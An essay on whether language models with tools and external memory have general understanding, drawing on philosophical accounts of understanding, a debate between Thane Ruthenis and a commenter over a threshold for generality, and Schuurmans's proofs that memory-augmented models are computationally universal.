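# Whether Language Models with Tools and Memory Have General Understanding

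## Language models, scaffolds and what it means to understand a domain

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to predict words in enormous collections of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Over the past few years, they have also begun placing the network inside an ordinary computer program that keeps notes for it, searches documents, runs code and lets it retry after a failure.

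People disagree about how much a language model with tools and memory can do. Some think it can come to understand subjects that its training never covered, much as mathematicians use algebra, paper and computers to understand 16-dimensional space, which nobody can picture. Others think a file of notes is no substitute for the change that a learner undergoes. The two camps often mean different things by "understand", and sometimes one is talking about the network alone while the other is talking about the network together with the program around it.

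### The model, its weights and its context window

A *model*, in the strict sense, is the network alone. It consists of a design and a long list of numbers called *weights*. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next in the training text. The weights hold whatever the model retains from that text. After training ends, using the model doesn't normally change the weights. Changing them takes a further round of training, called a *weight update*.

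The model works on the text in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Early models had room for a few pages, while current ones have room for whole books. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so a chatbot seems to remember what its user typed a minute ago only because the program behind it sends the earlier conversation with each new message.

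Text in the context window can change what a model does without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a model shown four words of an invented language with their plurals will usually form the plural of a fifth. Models also handle facts in the window differently from facts in the weights. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a failure called the reversal curse, in which models that could name a celebrity's parent often could not name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models reversed the relation without trouble when the facts were in the context window.

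### A scaffold at work

A *scaffold* is the software around a model. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, describes it as code that augments a model's capabilities, normally leaving out anything that alters the model's internals. The site also offers a shorter gloss, that a scaffold is any structure which calls a model as a subroutine. The gloss gets the direction of control right: the program runs, and from time to time it consults the model. The two together make a *scaffolded model*. (Van Duijn and colleagues call the program a harness, a word better kept for the scaffold that runs a model on a particular test.)

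Suppose a town library is thinking of shortening its loan period from four weeks to three. A librarian asks a scaffolded model how many more of last year's loans would have come back late under the new rule.

1. The scaffold puts together one piece of text: general instructions, a list of tools, and the librarian's request, which mentions in passing that staff cards start with a 9 and have no due date. It sends this text to the model.
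2. The model's first output is a request, in a format that the scaffold can recognise, to save a note: "Staff cards start with 9. Leave them out of late-return counts." The scaffold writes the note to a file. The file is *external memory*, information that sits outside the weights.
3. The scaffold calls the model again with everything so far in the window. This time the output is a short program that reads the loan records, drops the staff cards and counts the loans that lasted 22 to 28 days. The scaffold hands the program to a code interpreter, which executes it.
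4. The interpreter returns two numbers, 5,906 loans out of 41,212. The scaffold pastes them into the window and calls the model once more, and out comes an answer in plain English: about one loan in seven.
5. Two months later the librarian asks for the same figure for a branch library. The old conversation is no longer in the window. The scaffold searches its files for notes about loans, finds the one about staff cards and places it in front of the new request. The program that the model now writes leaves the staff cards out, though nobody has mentioned them this time.

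The weights in step 5 are the weights of step 1. Delete the note, and the model would very probably count the staff loans.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Donald Norman's example of a shopping list to explain why notes help. The list replaces a hard task, recalling what to buy, with an easy one, recognising it on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. The interpreter makes up for a different weakness by executing algorithms reliably. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct algorithm but fails to carry it out because it loses track of the values that change from step to step. They point out that people do this too, since anyone who can describe long division may still make a mistake when dividing 12,345 by 42.

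### Performing well, understanding, and understanding in general

If the library's figure is correct, the system performed well on this task, but that doesn't settle whether it understood anything about library loans. Many borrowers return books shortly before they are due, so with a three-week limit a good part of those 5,906 loans would have ended a week sooner. The figure is therefore an upper bound and a poor forecast. A system that understood lending would point this out, or at least get it right when the librarian asked.

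*General understanding* is the ability to learn to understand new domains, including ones unlike those already familiar, and to use that understanding. Whether the system's understanding is general is a further question, which depends on what happens when it finds something in the library unlike anything in its training text, such as a home-made catalogue with its own rules, and has to work out how it functions.

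In one well-documented case, a language model scored high on a test without understanding it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human scores on a test of argument. Each item gave an argument and two statements, and the task was to pick the statement consistent with the argument. One item defended voting rights for felons using the example of a teenager who stole a car, and its two statements were that car theft is a felony and that it is not. A research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When the group altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

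A child who understands that other people have their own beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confuses her. Van Duijn and colleagues use this case to distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given day.

Understanding particular subjects is also different from having general understanding. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024), Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik remark that people credit babies with general intelligence, even though babies understand very little, because babies will learn. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis similarly defines general intelligence by the ability to handle new domains. Conversely, a system might be competent in many subjects but unable to learn another. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the question of whether such systems are conscious separately.

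When Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the debate in 2022, it was about whether models on their own understood language. They cite a poll from that year that asked natural-language processing researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. People who thought models could understand language pointed to their fluent output and high test scores. Skeptics replied that training had taught the models the form of language without its meaning, since they had no experience of the world.

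Mitchell and Krakauer thought there were several disputes at once. Some people held that speaking of understanding in language models is a category error. Others asked whether these systems form anything like human concepts, meaning internal models of things and their causes. If they do not, their statistical correlations might still serve the same purpose on a large enough scale, perhaps as a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

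Four years later, van Duijn and colleagues still find the field deeply divided. Their inventory of evidence on linguistic understanding includes no behavioural tests of scaffolded models studied in interaction, and no evidence about the internal workings of these models.

### What philosophers have meant by it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates knowledge without understanding with the stock example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. Philosophers disagree about what this student lacks.

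On one account, understanding a domain means grasping how its facts depend on one another. Someone can know that a dough had yeast in it, that the kitchen was warm and that the dough doubled in an hour without connecting these facts. She understands why the dough rose once she sees that the yeast made it rise by giving off gas and that the warmth sped this up. But "grasp" and "see" are metaphors, and nobody can check from outside whether she has seen the connection.

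Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. A person who has this understanding can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases that are new to her. For example, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower. Someone who understands this can explain why potatoes take longer to cook there, and can work out that water gets hotter than usual in a pressure cooker.

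Models have an uneven record on abilities of this kind. Mancoridis and others (2025), cited by Van Duijn and colleagues, found that models defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to apply it, in ways that no human who could define it would. They call this Potemkin understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues also report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% when it was unlikely. Newer models that reason at length do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. A good explanation alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding, at least from a machine, and performance on the altered cases is stronger evidence.

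Philosophers dispute whether any of this goes beyond knowledge. Hills thinks it does, but Sullivan replied in 2018 that a person already needs the abilities on Hills's list in order to know things. Kunihisa Morita examines Sullivan's reply and suggests that knowledge depends heavily on how a person acquired a belief. On his view, acquiring it by luck prevents knowledge but not necessarily understanding. If Morita is right, acquiring an ability in an odd way, such as by predicting words in web pages, does not by itself rule out understanding.

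In "A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding" (2005), Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks count a theory as intelligible to a scientist if she can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. According to the kinetic theory, for example, heating a gas in a sealed vessel makes its molecules move faster, so they strike the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A physicist can see this before writing down an equation. Mitchell and Krakauer mention the complaint that quantum mechanics, by contrast, gives physicists an effective means of calculation but no conceptual understanding.

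In the library example, one can tell without running any code that a shorter loan period can only add late returns if borrowers keep their habits. A model that needed to run code to find this out would fail de Regt and Dieks's test for understanding, even if its count of late returns were exact.

Other accounts require less. Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, holds that someone understands a subject if she can extract the relevant information and use it, with the relevant cognitive capacities, to answer questions in that subject. On this account, a solicitor can understand tax law without having memorised the tax code, if she can find the provisions that bear on a case and work out what follows from them.

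In *Large Language Models* (2023), van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues consider understanding from the perspective of the person attributing it. People say that a colleague understands the accounts because it helps them predict what she will do without knowing anything about her brain. Van Dijk and colleagues propose asking when it would be useful to talk about models in the same way. One right or wrong answer is weak evidence for such a prediction, so they recommend running a test item several times, rephrasing it, and checking how confident the model was when it erred.

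### A definition by questions and scores

Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham are computer scientists who wanted a definition that someone could apply. In *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Leyton-Brown and Shoham observe that nobody ever just understands: a person understands arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. So they begin by fixing the scope. A domain, in their terms, has four parts:

- a set of questions Q;
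- a probability distribution Δ over Q, which fixes how likely each question is to come up, and so can give more weight to common or important ones;
- a set of answers A, which includes "I don't know";
- a scoring function S(q, a), which gives every answer to every question a score between 0 and 1.

An answer is *ridiculous* if it scores exactly 0. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It may well be a ridiculous answer to "what is 1 + 1?", but it is an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

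Two thresholds complete the definition. The passing grade PG is fairly high, for example 0.7. The limit on ridiculous answers, RID, is tiny. Write ans(q) for the answer that a system gives to question q. With q drawn at random from Δ, the system understands the scope if and only if both of these hold:

average of S(q, ans(q)) ≥ PG

probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0 ≤ RID

Leyton-Brown and Shoham choose RID by asking how many questions the system should be able to answer without a single absurdity. For a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without one, (1 − RID)^100 must be at least 0.95, so RID can be at most about 0.0005, or one absurd answer in 2,000 questions.

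A hypothetical example shows why both conditions are there. Suppose the scope is 10,000 equally likely questions, PG is 0.7 and RID is 0.0005, so a system may give ridiculous answers to at most five of them.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers | 9,000, each scoring 0.95 | 4,000, each scoring 0.9 |
| Middling answers | 900, each scoring 0.5 | 6,000 of "I don't know", each scoring 0.3 |
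| Ridiculous answers | 100 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Share of ridiculous answers | 0.01 | 0 |

By the definition, neither system understands the domain. System A easily exceeds the passing grade but gives twenty times as many ridiculous answers as the limit allows. System B gives no ridiculous answers but scores below the passing grade.

In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models at the time met both conditions only in very narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries, and cited ridiculous answers as one of the main reasons. Those models were far weaker than the models of 2026, so the judgment needs retesting before anyone applies it to current ones. A new test would be expensive. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that 1,000 random questions are often enough to estimate an average score, but that testing the limit on ridiculous answers takes something like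 10,000. A system that gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 questions could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of 0.003, nearly six times the limit. If a person has to judge each answer, at 10 dollars per answer, 10,000 answers cost 100,000 dollars.

Explanations can reduce the number of questions needed to test a system. Suppose that half the scope is multiplication and the system gives the exact procedure it uses to multiply. The testers can check the procedure once and use all their questions on the other half. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only explanations that amount to a definite procedure, such as an equation, a lookup table or a piece of code, and they assume that the system actually used the procedure and would use it every time.

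Given the knowing-doing gap, it is a lot to assume that a model without tools reaches its answer by the procedure it states. When a scaffold runs the model's code in an interpreter, that code is the procedure that produced the answer. A tool can therefore strengthen the case for understanding on this definition, though someone still has to test whether the model would write equally good code for the next question.

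An obvious objection is that this account judges understanding only by behaviour. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that very large models may find statistical shortcuts through any test, as BERT did on one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham partly answer this by sampling questions at random from a wide scope, which must include the natural rephrasings of every question. They can offer only the pragmatist's reply to someone who holds that understanding is an inner state regardless of behaviour, which is that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept.

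The paper states a limitation that matters more here. Its framework assesses whether an agent in a given state understands a given scope, but doesn't cover how an agent comes to understand anything. It can therefore be used to certify understanding of one domain after another, but not general understanding, which is an ability to gain such understanding.

### Help as a catalyst

Zhang and colleagues centre their account on outside help. They describe a subject's understanding of something by the full set of outputs it produces from relevant inputs. A *verifier*, which can be a person or another system, decides which inputs are relevant and how good the outputs are. A *catalyst* is anything that, when added to the inputs, improves this set in the verifier's judgment. In one of their examples, the catalyst is a path that visits every point on a map and is shorter than a given length. Finding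 such a path can be extremely hard, but checking a supplied one is easy. A person who has the path gives better answers about the map.

Zhang and colleagues' other example is Bob, who is bad at explaining or recognising safe driving but has an excellent record because he obeys prompts from his car's safety system. The system contains many rules for safe driving but cannot drive. One can treat Bob and the system as a single subject that drives safely, but Zhang and colleagues think this hides Bob's dependence on an aid. They prefer to examine what each part contributes separately. They call a catalyst that forms part of the subject an *inner catalyst*, such as the knowledge in a person's head or a neural network's weights.

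The definition of a catalyst is very broad. It includes a tidy desk and, as the paper acknowledges, gravity. The paper suggests focusing on catalysts that are reusable, easy to transfer, and take little effort to store and consult. A drawback of this breadth is that the account sets no fixed threshold above which a subject counts as understanding. It describes how well a subject performs and with what help.

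### The student with the open book

A student sits an open-book examination on heat and gases and scores 85 out of 100. Without the book she would have scored 30.

Rancourt's account is the most favorable to her. She found the relevant passages and used them to answer the questions, and his definition, as worded, does not require the information to come from memory. It does require her to extract and use the information herself. If the examiners copied their questions word for word from the exercises at the back of the book, she only needed to match strings, and her mark is not evidence that she extracted or used the information herself.

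On Hills's list, a person can get the facts from the book, including the reason, and still show that she understands. But she has to explain the reason in her own words and work through altered cases herself, so an examiner who follows Hills would let her keep the book and set problems whose answers are not in it. On the grasping account, she can also look up the facts as long as she connects them. Some philosophers go further and hold that the connecting itself can be done through diagrams and instruments.

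De Regt and Dieks have the strictest view of outside aids. An engineer may look up a number in steam tables, as all engineers do, but this doesn't count towards her understanding of the theory. She shows that understanding if she can tell, before opening the tables, that the pressure will go up.

For Leyton-Brown and Shoham, the student with the book and the student without it are two question-answering systems. If the passing grade is 0.7, the examination is long enough and there are no ridiculous answers, one system understands the subject and the other does not. Few examinations are long enough. For example, an average of 0.9 over ten questions is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average as low as 0.55. The definition does not forbid aids or specify which system should be called the student.

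Van Dijk and colleagues would consider what the word "understands" leads people to expect. An employer told that she understands would predict her work well as long as the book stayed on her desk, but would be badly misled if he took it away. Her own opinion of whether she understands is not much help. Cardiff University's *What is Google Doing to Us?* describes nine experiments by Fisher and colleagues (2015). In the first, people who had looked up explanations on the internet rated themselves better able to answer questions on an unrelated topic. Later experiments in the series found that people were mistaking knowledge on the internet for their own, and ruled out general overconfidence.

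Zhang and colleagues would say that the book is a catalyst worth 55 marks. They would also test what she can do next month, which the other accounts don't do. If she can then answer without the book, she has turned an external catalyst into an inner one. On their account, a subject's ability to learn is its ability to use what it takes in to change its own inner catalysts.

If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the library's note about staff cards lies outside it, and the model has learned nothing. Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea of an extended mind would suggest drawing the boundary around the whole scaffolded model. The note is then an inner catalyst, and writing it down was a small piece of learning. Zhang and colleagues see promise in this wider boundary because a language model, unlike most other machine-learning models, can use its own earlier outputs as catalysts. They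 consider this a possible foundation for a system that learns, but concede that the note-keeping systems of 2024 did not yet learn as well as people do.

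## Whether there is a threshold between narrow and general understanding

On most accounts, understanding a subject comes in degrees. A student can understand magnetism slightly, or well, or better with a textbook than without one. It is less clear that general understanding also comes in degrees. Perhaps a system either has it or lacks it, and skill in any number of particular subjects is not enough. In that case, we could not determine whether a model with tools and memory has general understanding by listing the many things it does well.

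Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, "with nothing in-between". He wrote the essay to explain why he expects advanced AI to be hard to control, but his argument about generality can be assessed separately.

### The analogy with universal computers

Ruthenis's main analogy comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table lists what to write, which way to move the head, and which state to enter next.

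Some of these tables are *universal*. A machine with a universal table can imitate any other Turing machine step by step if its tape contains a description of that machine. Computer scientists call a system *Turing-complete* if it can do the same, given enough time and memory. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all of them accept, such a system can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Some computations are impossible for a system that isn't Turing-complete, however fast it is.

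So an important capability can be all or nothing. Ruthenis also compares general intelligence to probability theory, where any reasoner that meets a few modest requirements for consistency ends up with the same rules. He suspects that there is likewise essentially one way to have general intelligence.

These analogies show only that such a property is possible. Ruthenis bases his argument that it exists on people. He claims that people can model any mathematical object, and can also combine many objects into a new one with its own rules, as when they think about a market instead of individual traders. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, it follows that people can understand anything, up to limits of working memory that pen and paper help with. He also thinks that any mind able to cope with the world needs this ability, because the world is far too big to fit in a mind.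 The mind has to work with summaries, and it can't know beforehand what kind of object the next summary will contain.

Most of this argument depends on the claim about people, which is difficult to check. Ruthenis says that if it were false, octopuses, for example, would often carry out sequences of actions that clearly benefited them, and we would be fundamentally unable to work out why. But he says we always seem to be able to work out what an animal is doing. That is some evidence for the claim, but a real gap in human understanding might look just like an ordinary unsolved problem. If scientists had failed to explain something for a century, they wouldn't know whether they were incapable of understanding it or just hadn't solved it yet.

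### Planning from the rules alone

In the comments under the essay, Ruthenis specifies what he thinks lies beyond the threshold. He says a universally capable system needs a way to construct any mathematical object, so that it can model whatever environment it meets, and a planner that can use any such object to decide what to do. He identifies general intelligence with the planner. He says that the planner requires Turing-completeness, and that it is all-or-nothing because Turing-completeness is.

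Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe. Someone tells them the rules and says that in an hour they will play a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects them to win easily. They might play practice games in their head during the hour, but he thinks most of the preparation happens before that, when they look over the rules and notice, for instance, that the centre is a good square to take.

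One can work this out from the rules by counting, without playing a game or imagining one. The eight winning lines are three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The centre square lies on four of them, each corner on three, and each of the other squares on two.

Ruthenis contrasts this with an animal that tastes an unfamiliar fruit and so learns both that the fruit exists and whether it is good to eat. Without the planner, he says, a mind would gain nothing from a concept it had constructed before any experience, because its planning machinery couldn't use it.

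But tic-tac-toe doesn't isolate this faculty very well. A short program that accepts the rules of a two-player board game and searches every line of play will also play tic-tac-toe perfectly from the rules alone. A laptop can quickly search all 255,168 possible games. Given the rules of chess, the same program could not finish in any practical amount of time. The program is therefore already a planner that accepts any finite game of this kind, but it can't find good moves without searching everything.

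Counting the lines is a shortcut, presumably the kind Ruthenis has in mind, since he says that people don't start from random moves even in imagined games. But some shortcuts are better than others, and a system can be good at finding them in some games and bad in others. Ruthenis could reply that finding shortcuts for any new game is a single ability, but he would still need to show that this ability doesn't come in degrees. Its dependence on Turing-completeness doesn't show that, just as a radio being either on or off doesn't show that its reception is either perfect or absent.

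### A tree of modules with slots to fill

Ruthenis thinks language models lack the planner, and he offers an explanation of how they do so well without it. If a prompt sets a variable called "vulpnftj" to −1 and then asks for 3 + vulpnftj, the model answers 2. The name almost certainly never appeared as a variable in the training text, so the model has picked up something new from its context window.

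He finds this kind of learning unimpressive. The model may contain something like an arithmetic module with a list of variables, where each entry has a slot for a name and a slot for a value. The prompt fills these slots with a new name and its value, but the slots themselves were formed during training.

Ruthenis claims that models do everything this way. He pictures a tree of modules that become more abstract towards the top. A module for learning a variable's name is near the bottom. The modules above it are, in ascending order, for solving an arithmetic equation, with a slot for the equation's structure, for solving equations in general, and for mathematical reasoning. Other branches cover physics, philosophy and literary analysis. A model asked to ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan uses several branches, because it has to combine its information about him with its information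 about 13th-century thought.

The modules can be combined in an enormous number of ways, which explains why it's so hard to find a prompt the model can't handle. But training built all the modules, and the model gains no new ones while it is in use. Ruthenis says that, in the terms of intelligence testing, the model has a lot of crystallized intelligence (what it has already learned) and no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new).

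He concedes, however, that a model that can imitate a thousand authors can probably imitate one with a newly invented style, and that a model that has mastered a hundred board games may well be able to play another. He accepts that, in the limit, this "goes all the way to full general intelligence". But he objects that training a bigger and bigger tree may be an extremely inefficient way to get there.

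This concession makes his theory difficult to test. If a model plays an unfamiliar game well, Ruthenis can say that the game was close to ones it already knew. He says that inventing a new field of science would be proof, but thinks only a strongly superhuman system could do it. Poor performance would not show that the planner was missing either. He points out that humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size, so a general mind may look unimpressive for a long time. He also says that nobody has tools that could check for the planner inside a model.

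As direct evidence, he offers an impression that language models' ideas were "stale" and included no scientific breakthroughs. That was in the spring of 2023, so anyone who wants to use this evidence now has to gather it again from current systems.

### The reply that the threshold is very low

A commenter who posts as cfoster0 accepts that Turing-completeness is a threshold, but argues that very simple systems cross it and that there is no further threshold above it. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule therefore has only eight cases, yet with a suitable starting pattern it can carry out any computation. If cognition is like this, neural networks of 1995 may already have been past the threshold, and the improvements since then have been in other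 respects.

cfoster0 asks where the jump is supposed to be. It could be in the architecture, meaning the basic parts of the system and how they connect. There is a real jump there, when a system with a fixed set of states gains a memory that it can read and write, but many animals seem to have made it, as have ordinary computers. It could also be in the learning algorithm. Several very general ones are known, none of them is efficient across the board, and cfoster0 sees no sign that people have a special one that other animals lack.

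That leaves the content, which is whatever a mind has learned. The commenter agrees that people differ vastly from other animals in this respect, and attributes the difference to language and culture, which let people build on what others have found out. This accumulation was gradual and needed no new faculty.

The commenter also mentions AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. Nobody can run AIXI itself, but researchers have built approximations. If generality mattered most, these approximations should have been a great step forward. As far as cfoster0 knows, they have improved results much less than other changes have.

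Ruthenis replies that if a general algorithm were simple and useful even to small systems, programmers would have found it last century and would now use it everywhere. He thinks a general algorithm is useful only to a system that already has a large stock of concepts and rules of thumb. cfoster0 answers that a low threshold doesn't imply that useful results come easily. A minimal system may be able to run any program, but that doesn't help anyone find the program they want.

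cfoster0 and Ruthenis both think that a capable mind needs a great deal of accumulated content, but they disagree about whether it also needs a distinct planner. cfoster0 says that language and culture are enough to explain the gap between people and other animals. Ruthenis says that nothing could have language and culture without the planner. On Ruthenis's view, language and culture always occur with a planner, so comparing people with animals can't show which explains the gap. Ruthenis suggests that they won't get further without mathematical frameworks and experiments.

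The commenter's theory has fewer parts, which is a reason to prefer it until someone finds a fact it can't explain. It also suggests ordinary reasons a language model might be unable to learn a new branch of physics, such as having too little memory or not running a learning algorithm while in use. A scaffold can supply memory, and cfoster0 remarks in passing that scaffolded models don't seem obviously less general than people, who are said to understand 16-dimensional space.

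### A fixed model with a read-write memory

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, shows precisely how much memory adds in theory. He starts with a model that has no added memory. Its context window is limited, and if it always outputs the likeliest continuation, it always gives the same answer to the same text. He points out that these limits make it equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A finite automaton can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because some formulas will have more open brackets than it can count.

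Schuurmans then gives the model a memory, a dictionary that stores a piece of text or a number under each name. A simple program passes text between the model and the memory. He restricts this program to basic pattern matching so that nobody can say it does the real computing.

The aim is to imitate a universal Turing machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. The dictionary holds the tape, with one entry per cell, the position of the head, and a prompt for each state. State A's prompt is roughly: "The result is 'write 0, move right, go to B', but if the current symbol is 1, the result is 'write 1, move right, go to A'. What is the result?" A block of worked examples comes before it. One cycle goes as follows.

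1. **Read.** The program looks up the prompt for the current state, say A, and the position of the head, say cell 42. It finds a 0 in that cell and inserts it into the prompt where the current symbol belongs.
2. **Prompt the model.** The model receives this text. Since 0 is not 1, the exception doesn't apply, and the correct output is "write 0, move right, go to B" in a compact notation.
3. **Write.** The program picks out the instructions in the output by pattern matching. It stores a 0 in cell 42 and makes B's prompt the next one to use.
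4. **Move.** It adds 1 to the position of the head, which is now at cell 43, and starts again.

Suppose that cells 42, 43 and 44 hold 0, 0 and 1 at the start. The first four cycles are:

| Cycle | State | Cell | Symbol read | Model's output | Cells 42–44 afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 42 | 0 | write 0, move right, go to B | 0 0 1 |
| 2 | B | 43 | 0 | write 1, move right, go to C | 0 1 1 |
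| 3 | C | 44 | 1 | write 0, move left, go to E | 0 1 0 |
| 4 | E | 43 | 1 | write 1, move left, go to D | 0 1 0 |

In cycle 4 the head is back at cell 43 and reads the 1 from cycle 2. The model retains nothing from cycle 2, so the 1 is there only because the dictionary stored it.

With 15 states and two symbols, there are at most 30 situations in which the model has to answer, and in fact there are 29, because state F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts through Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without updating the weights, and it answered every one correctly. This completes the proof, because if every possible cycle matches the Turing machine, so does a run of any length, and since the machine is universal, the model with its dictionary is too.

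Schuurmans reports that the method did not work with every model he considered, and that the prompts needed careful engineering. He couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so each prompt states a default result and then an exception. A smaller universal machine, with six states and four symbols, would have needed three conditions per state, and he couldn't get it to work without a much clumsier construction. Those were early models, and he expected better ones to have less trouble.

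### The 2024 result without a dictionary

The pattern matching remained a weak point because it did some of the computing outside the model. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes both the pattern matching and the dictionary by letting the text be longer than the model's window. At each step, the model reads the symbols in the window and adds its output to the end of the text, and the window moves forward by one symbol.

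A *Lag system*, a simple kind of computer that Wang described in 1963, does almost exactly this. It looks at the first few symbols of a string, appends whatever its rules prescribe, and deletes the first symbol. If every rule just copies the first symbol to the end, then ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, and so on. Because the string rotates, a system that only looks at the start of the string will eventually see all of it. With better-chosen rules, the string can serve as the tape of a Turing machine.

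Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a Lag system can simulate any Turing machine while reading only two symbols at a time. For the same 15-state machine, they need 2,027 rules and an alphabet of 262 symbols. Some rules must output two symbols, because otherwise the string could never grow and the system could not simulate every Turing machine. They then wrote a single system prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

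This way of computing is too slow to be practical. On a string of n symbols, moving the head one cell to the left takes 2n steps, and moving it one cell to the right takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of n. For a string of 1,000 symbols, a move to the left takes 2,000 calls to the model, and a move to the right takes on the order of a billion.

The model still needs a program to store the text outside the window and feed it in piece by piece, although the paper describes the model as unaided. That text is external memory, just as the librarian's note about staff cards was. The model no longer needs a filing system or a program that interprets its outputs.

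### Putting a card in the model's place

Flan-U-PaLM could be replaced in the 2023 system with a trivial program that looks up the answer to each of the 29 prompts in a table. If the dictionary and the pattern matching stayed as they are, the new system would produce the same output from the same tape, and it would be universal for the same reason as the old one.

So the universality of a scaffolded model is no evidence that it understands anything beyond what is on the card. By Leyton-Brown and Shoham's behavioural definition, the card itself could be said to understand a domain of 29 questions. Schuurmans's proof used a small, reliable part of the model's behaviour, and he had to suppress the rest to get it. The proof didn't use the knowledge of language, history and physics that makes people wonder whether models understand.

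A model's equivalence to a lookup table doesn't show that it can't understand. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that for any model that has a fixed window and always gives the same answer to the same text, there is a set of rules, one for each possible text, that behaves identically. If the window holds 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of rules has more than 18,000 digits, so nobody could write the table down. Any device that takes in a limited amount of information and responds to it in a fixed way has such a table, so the table's existence doesn't show how the device arrives at its responses.

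A universal machine also does nothing of interest without a program. If a step-by-step procedure exists for working out how an unfamiliar library catalogue functions, a universal system can carry it out, but someone has to find the procedure first. General understanding would include finding it. This is cfoster0's point about minimal systems again, and it implies that universality alone is not enough for generality.

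The proof answers the objection that a bounded context window puts some computations permanently beyond a scaffolded model. It assumes unlimited memory, which no real system has, but by that standard a laptop isn't universal either, nor is a mathematician with a finite supply of paper. If people have general understanding despite this limit, the limit alone can't rule it out for a scaffolded model.

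Reliability is a more practical worry. Schuurmans could test every prompt that his system would send. A scaffolded model in ordinary use gets prompts that nobody has tested, and its mistakes can build up. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors aren't corrected, a task of 1,000 steps is completed without error only about 37% of the time.

### What each side still has to show

Ruthenis can accept all of this. He had already allowed in the thread that a finite set of states with a memory is enough to model any environment, but he claimed that such a system couldn't use its models without the planner. Universality doesn't refute that claim, but it is a problem for the tree of modules. Suppose one of the modules is "write a program and run it", with a slot for the program, which is roughly what a scaffold with a code interpreter provides. The slot can hold any program, so "only filling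 slots" no longer limits what the system can do. Any limit has to come from which programs the model would actually write in unfamiliar situations.

Ruthenis would presumably say that coming up with the right program is the planner's job. That may be so, but he would then need to name, before seeing the results, a kind of task that a modest general mind could do and a fixed tree with memory and an interpreter could not. Otherwise, he could attribute any success to closeness to the training text.

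The low-threshold side has to show something different, that a scaffolded model will acquire the content it needs. This doesn't follow even if no faculty is missing. People built up their content by learning from experience and passing on the results, whereas a model gets nearly all of its content from training. The commenter's theory predicts that a system with enough memory can keep adding to its content. To support this, someone has to put a model with fixed weights in a domain that its training didn't cover and show that what it writes down helps it with later problems, without costing an absurd amount. If the files keep growing and the later problems get no easier, then something is missing, whether or not it is a planner.

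## How people understand spaces of many dimensions, and the comparison with models

In the discussion of Ruthenis's essay, cfoster0 made the remark about 16-dimensional space in brackets and never developed it. It contains an argument that matters to anyone who thinks a model can't understand a subject because it needs tools for it. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People cannot reliably manipulate 16-dimensional objects in their heads.
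2. People can understand how 16-dimensional space works, with the help of algebra, paper and computers.
3. Therefore, needing aids does not rule out understanding.
4. What does not rule out understanding in a person does not rule it out in a scaffolded model, unless some relevant difference separates the two.
5. Therefore, needing aids does not rule out understanding in a scaffolded model.

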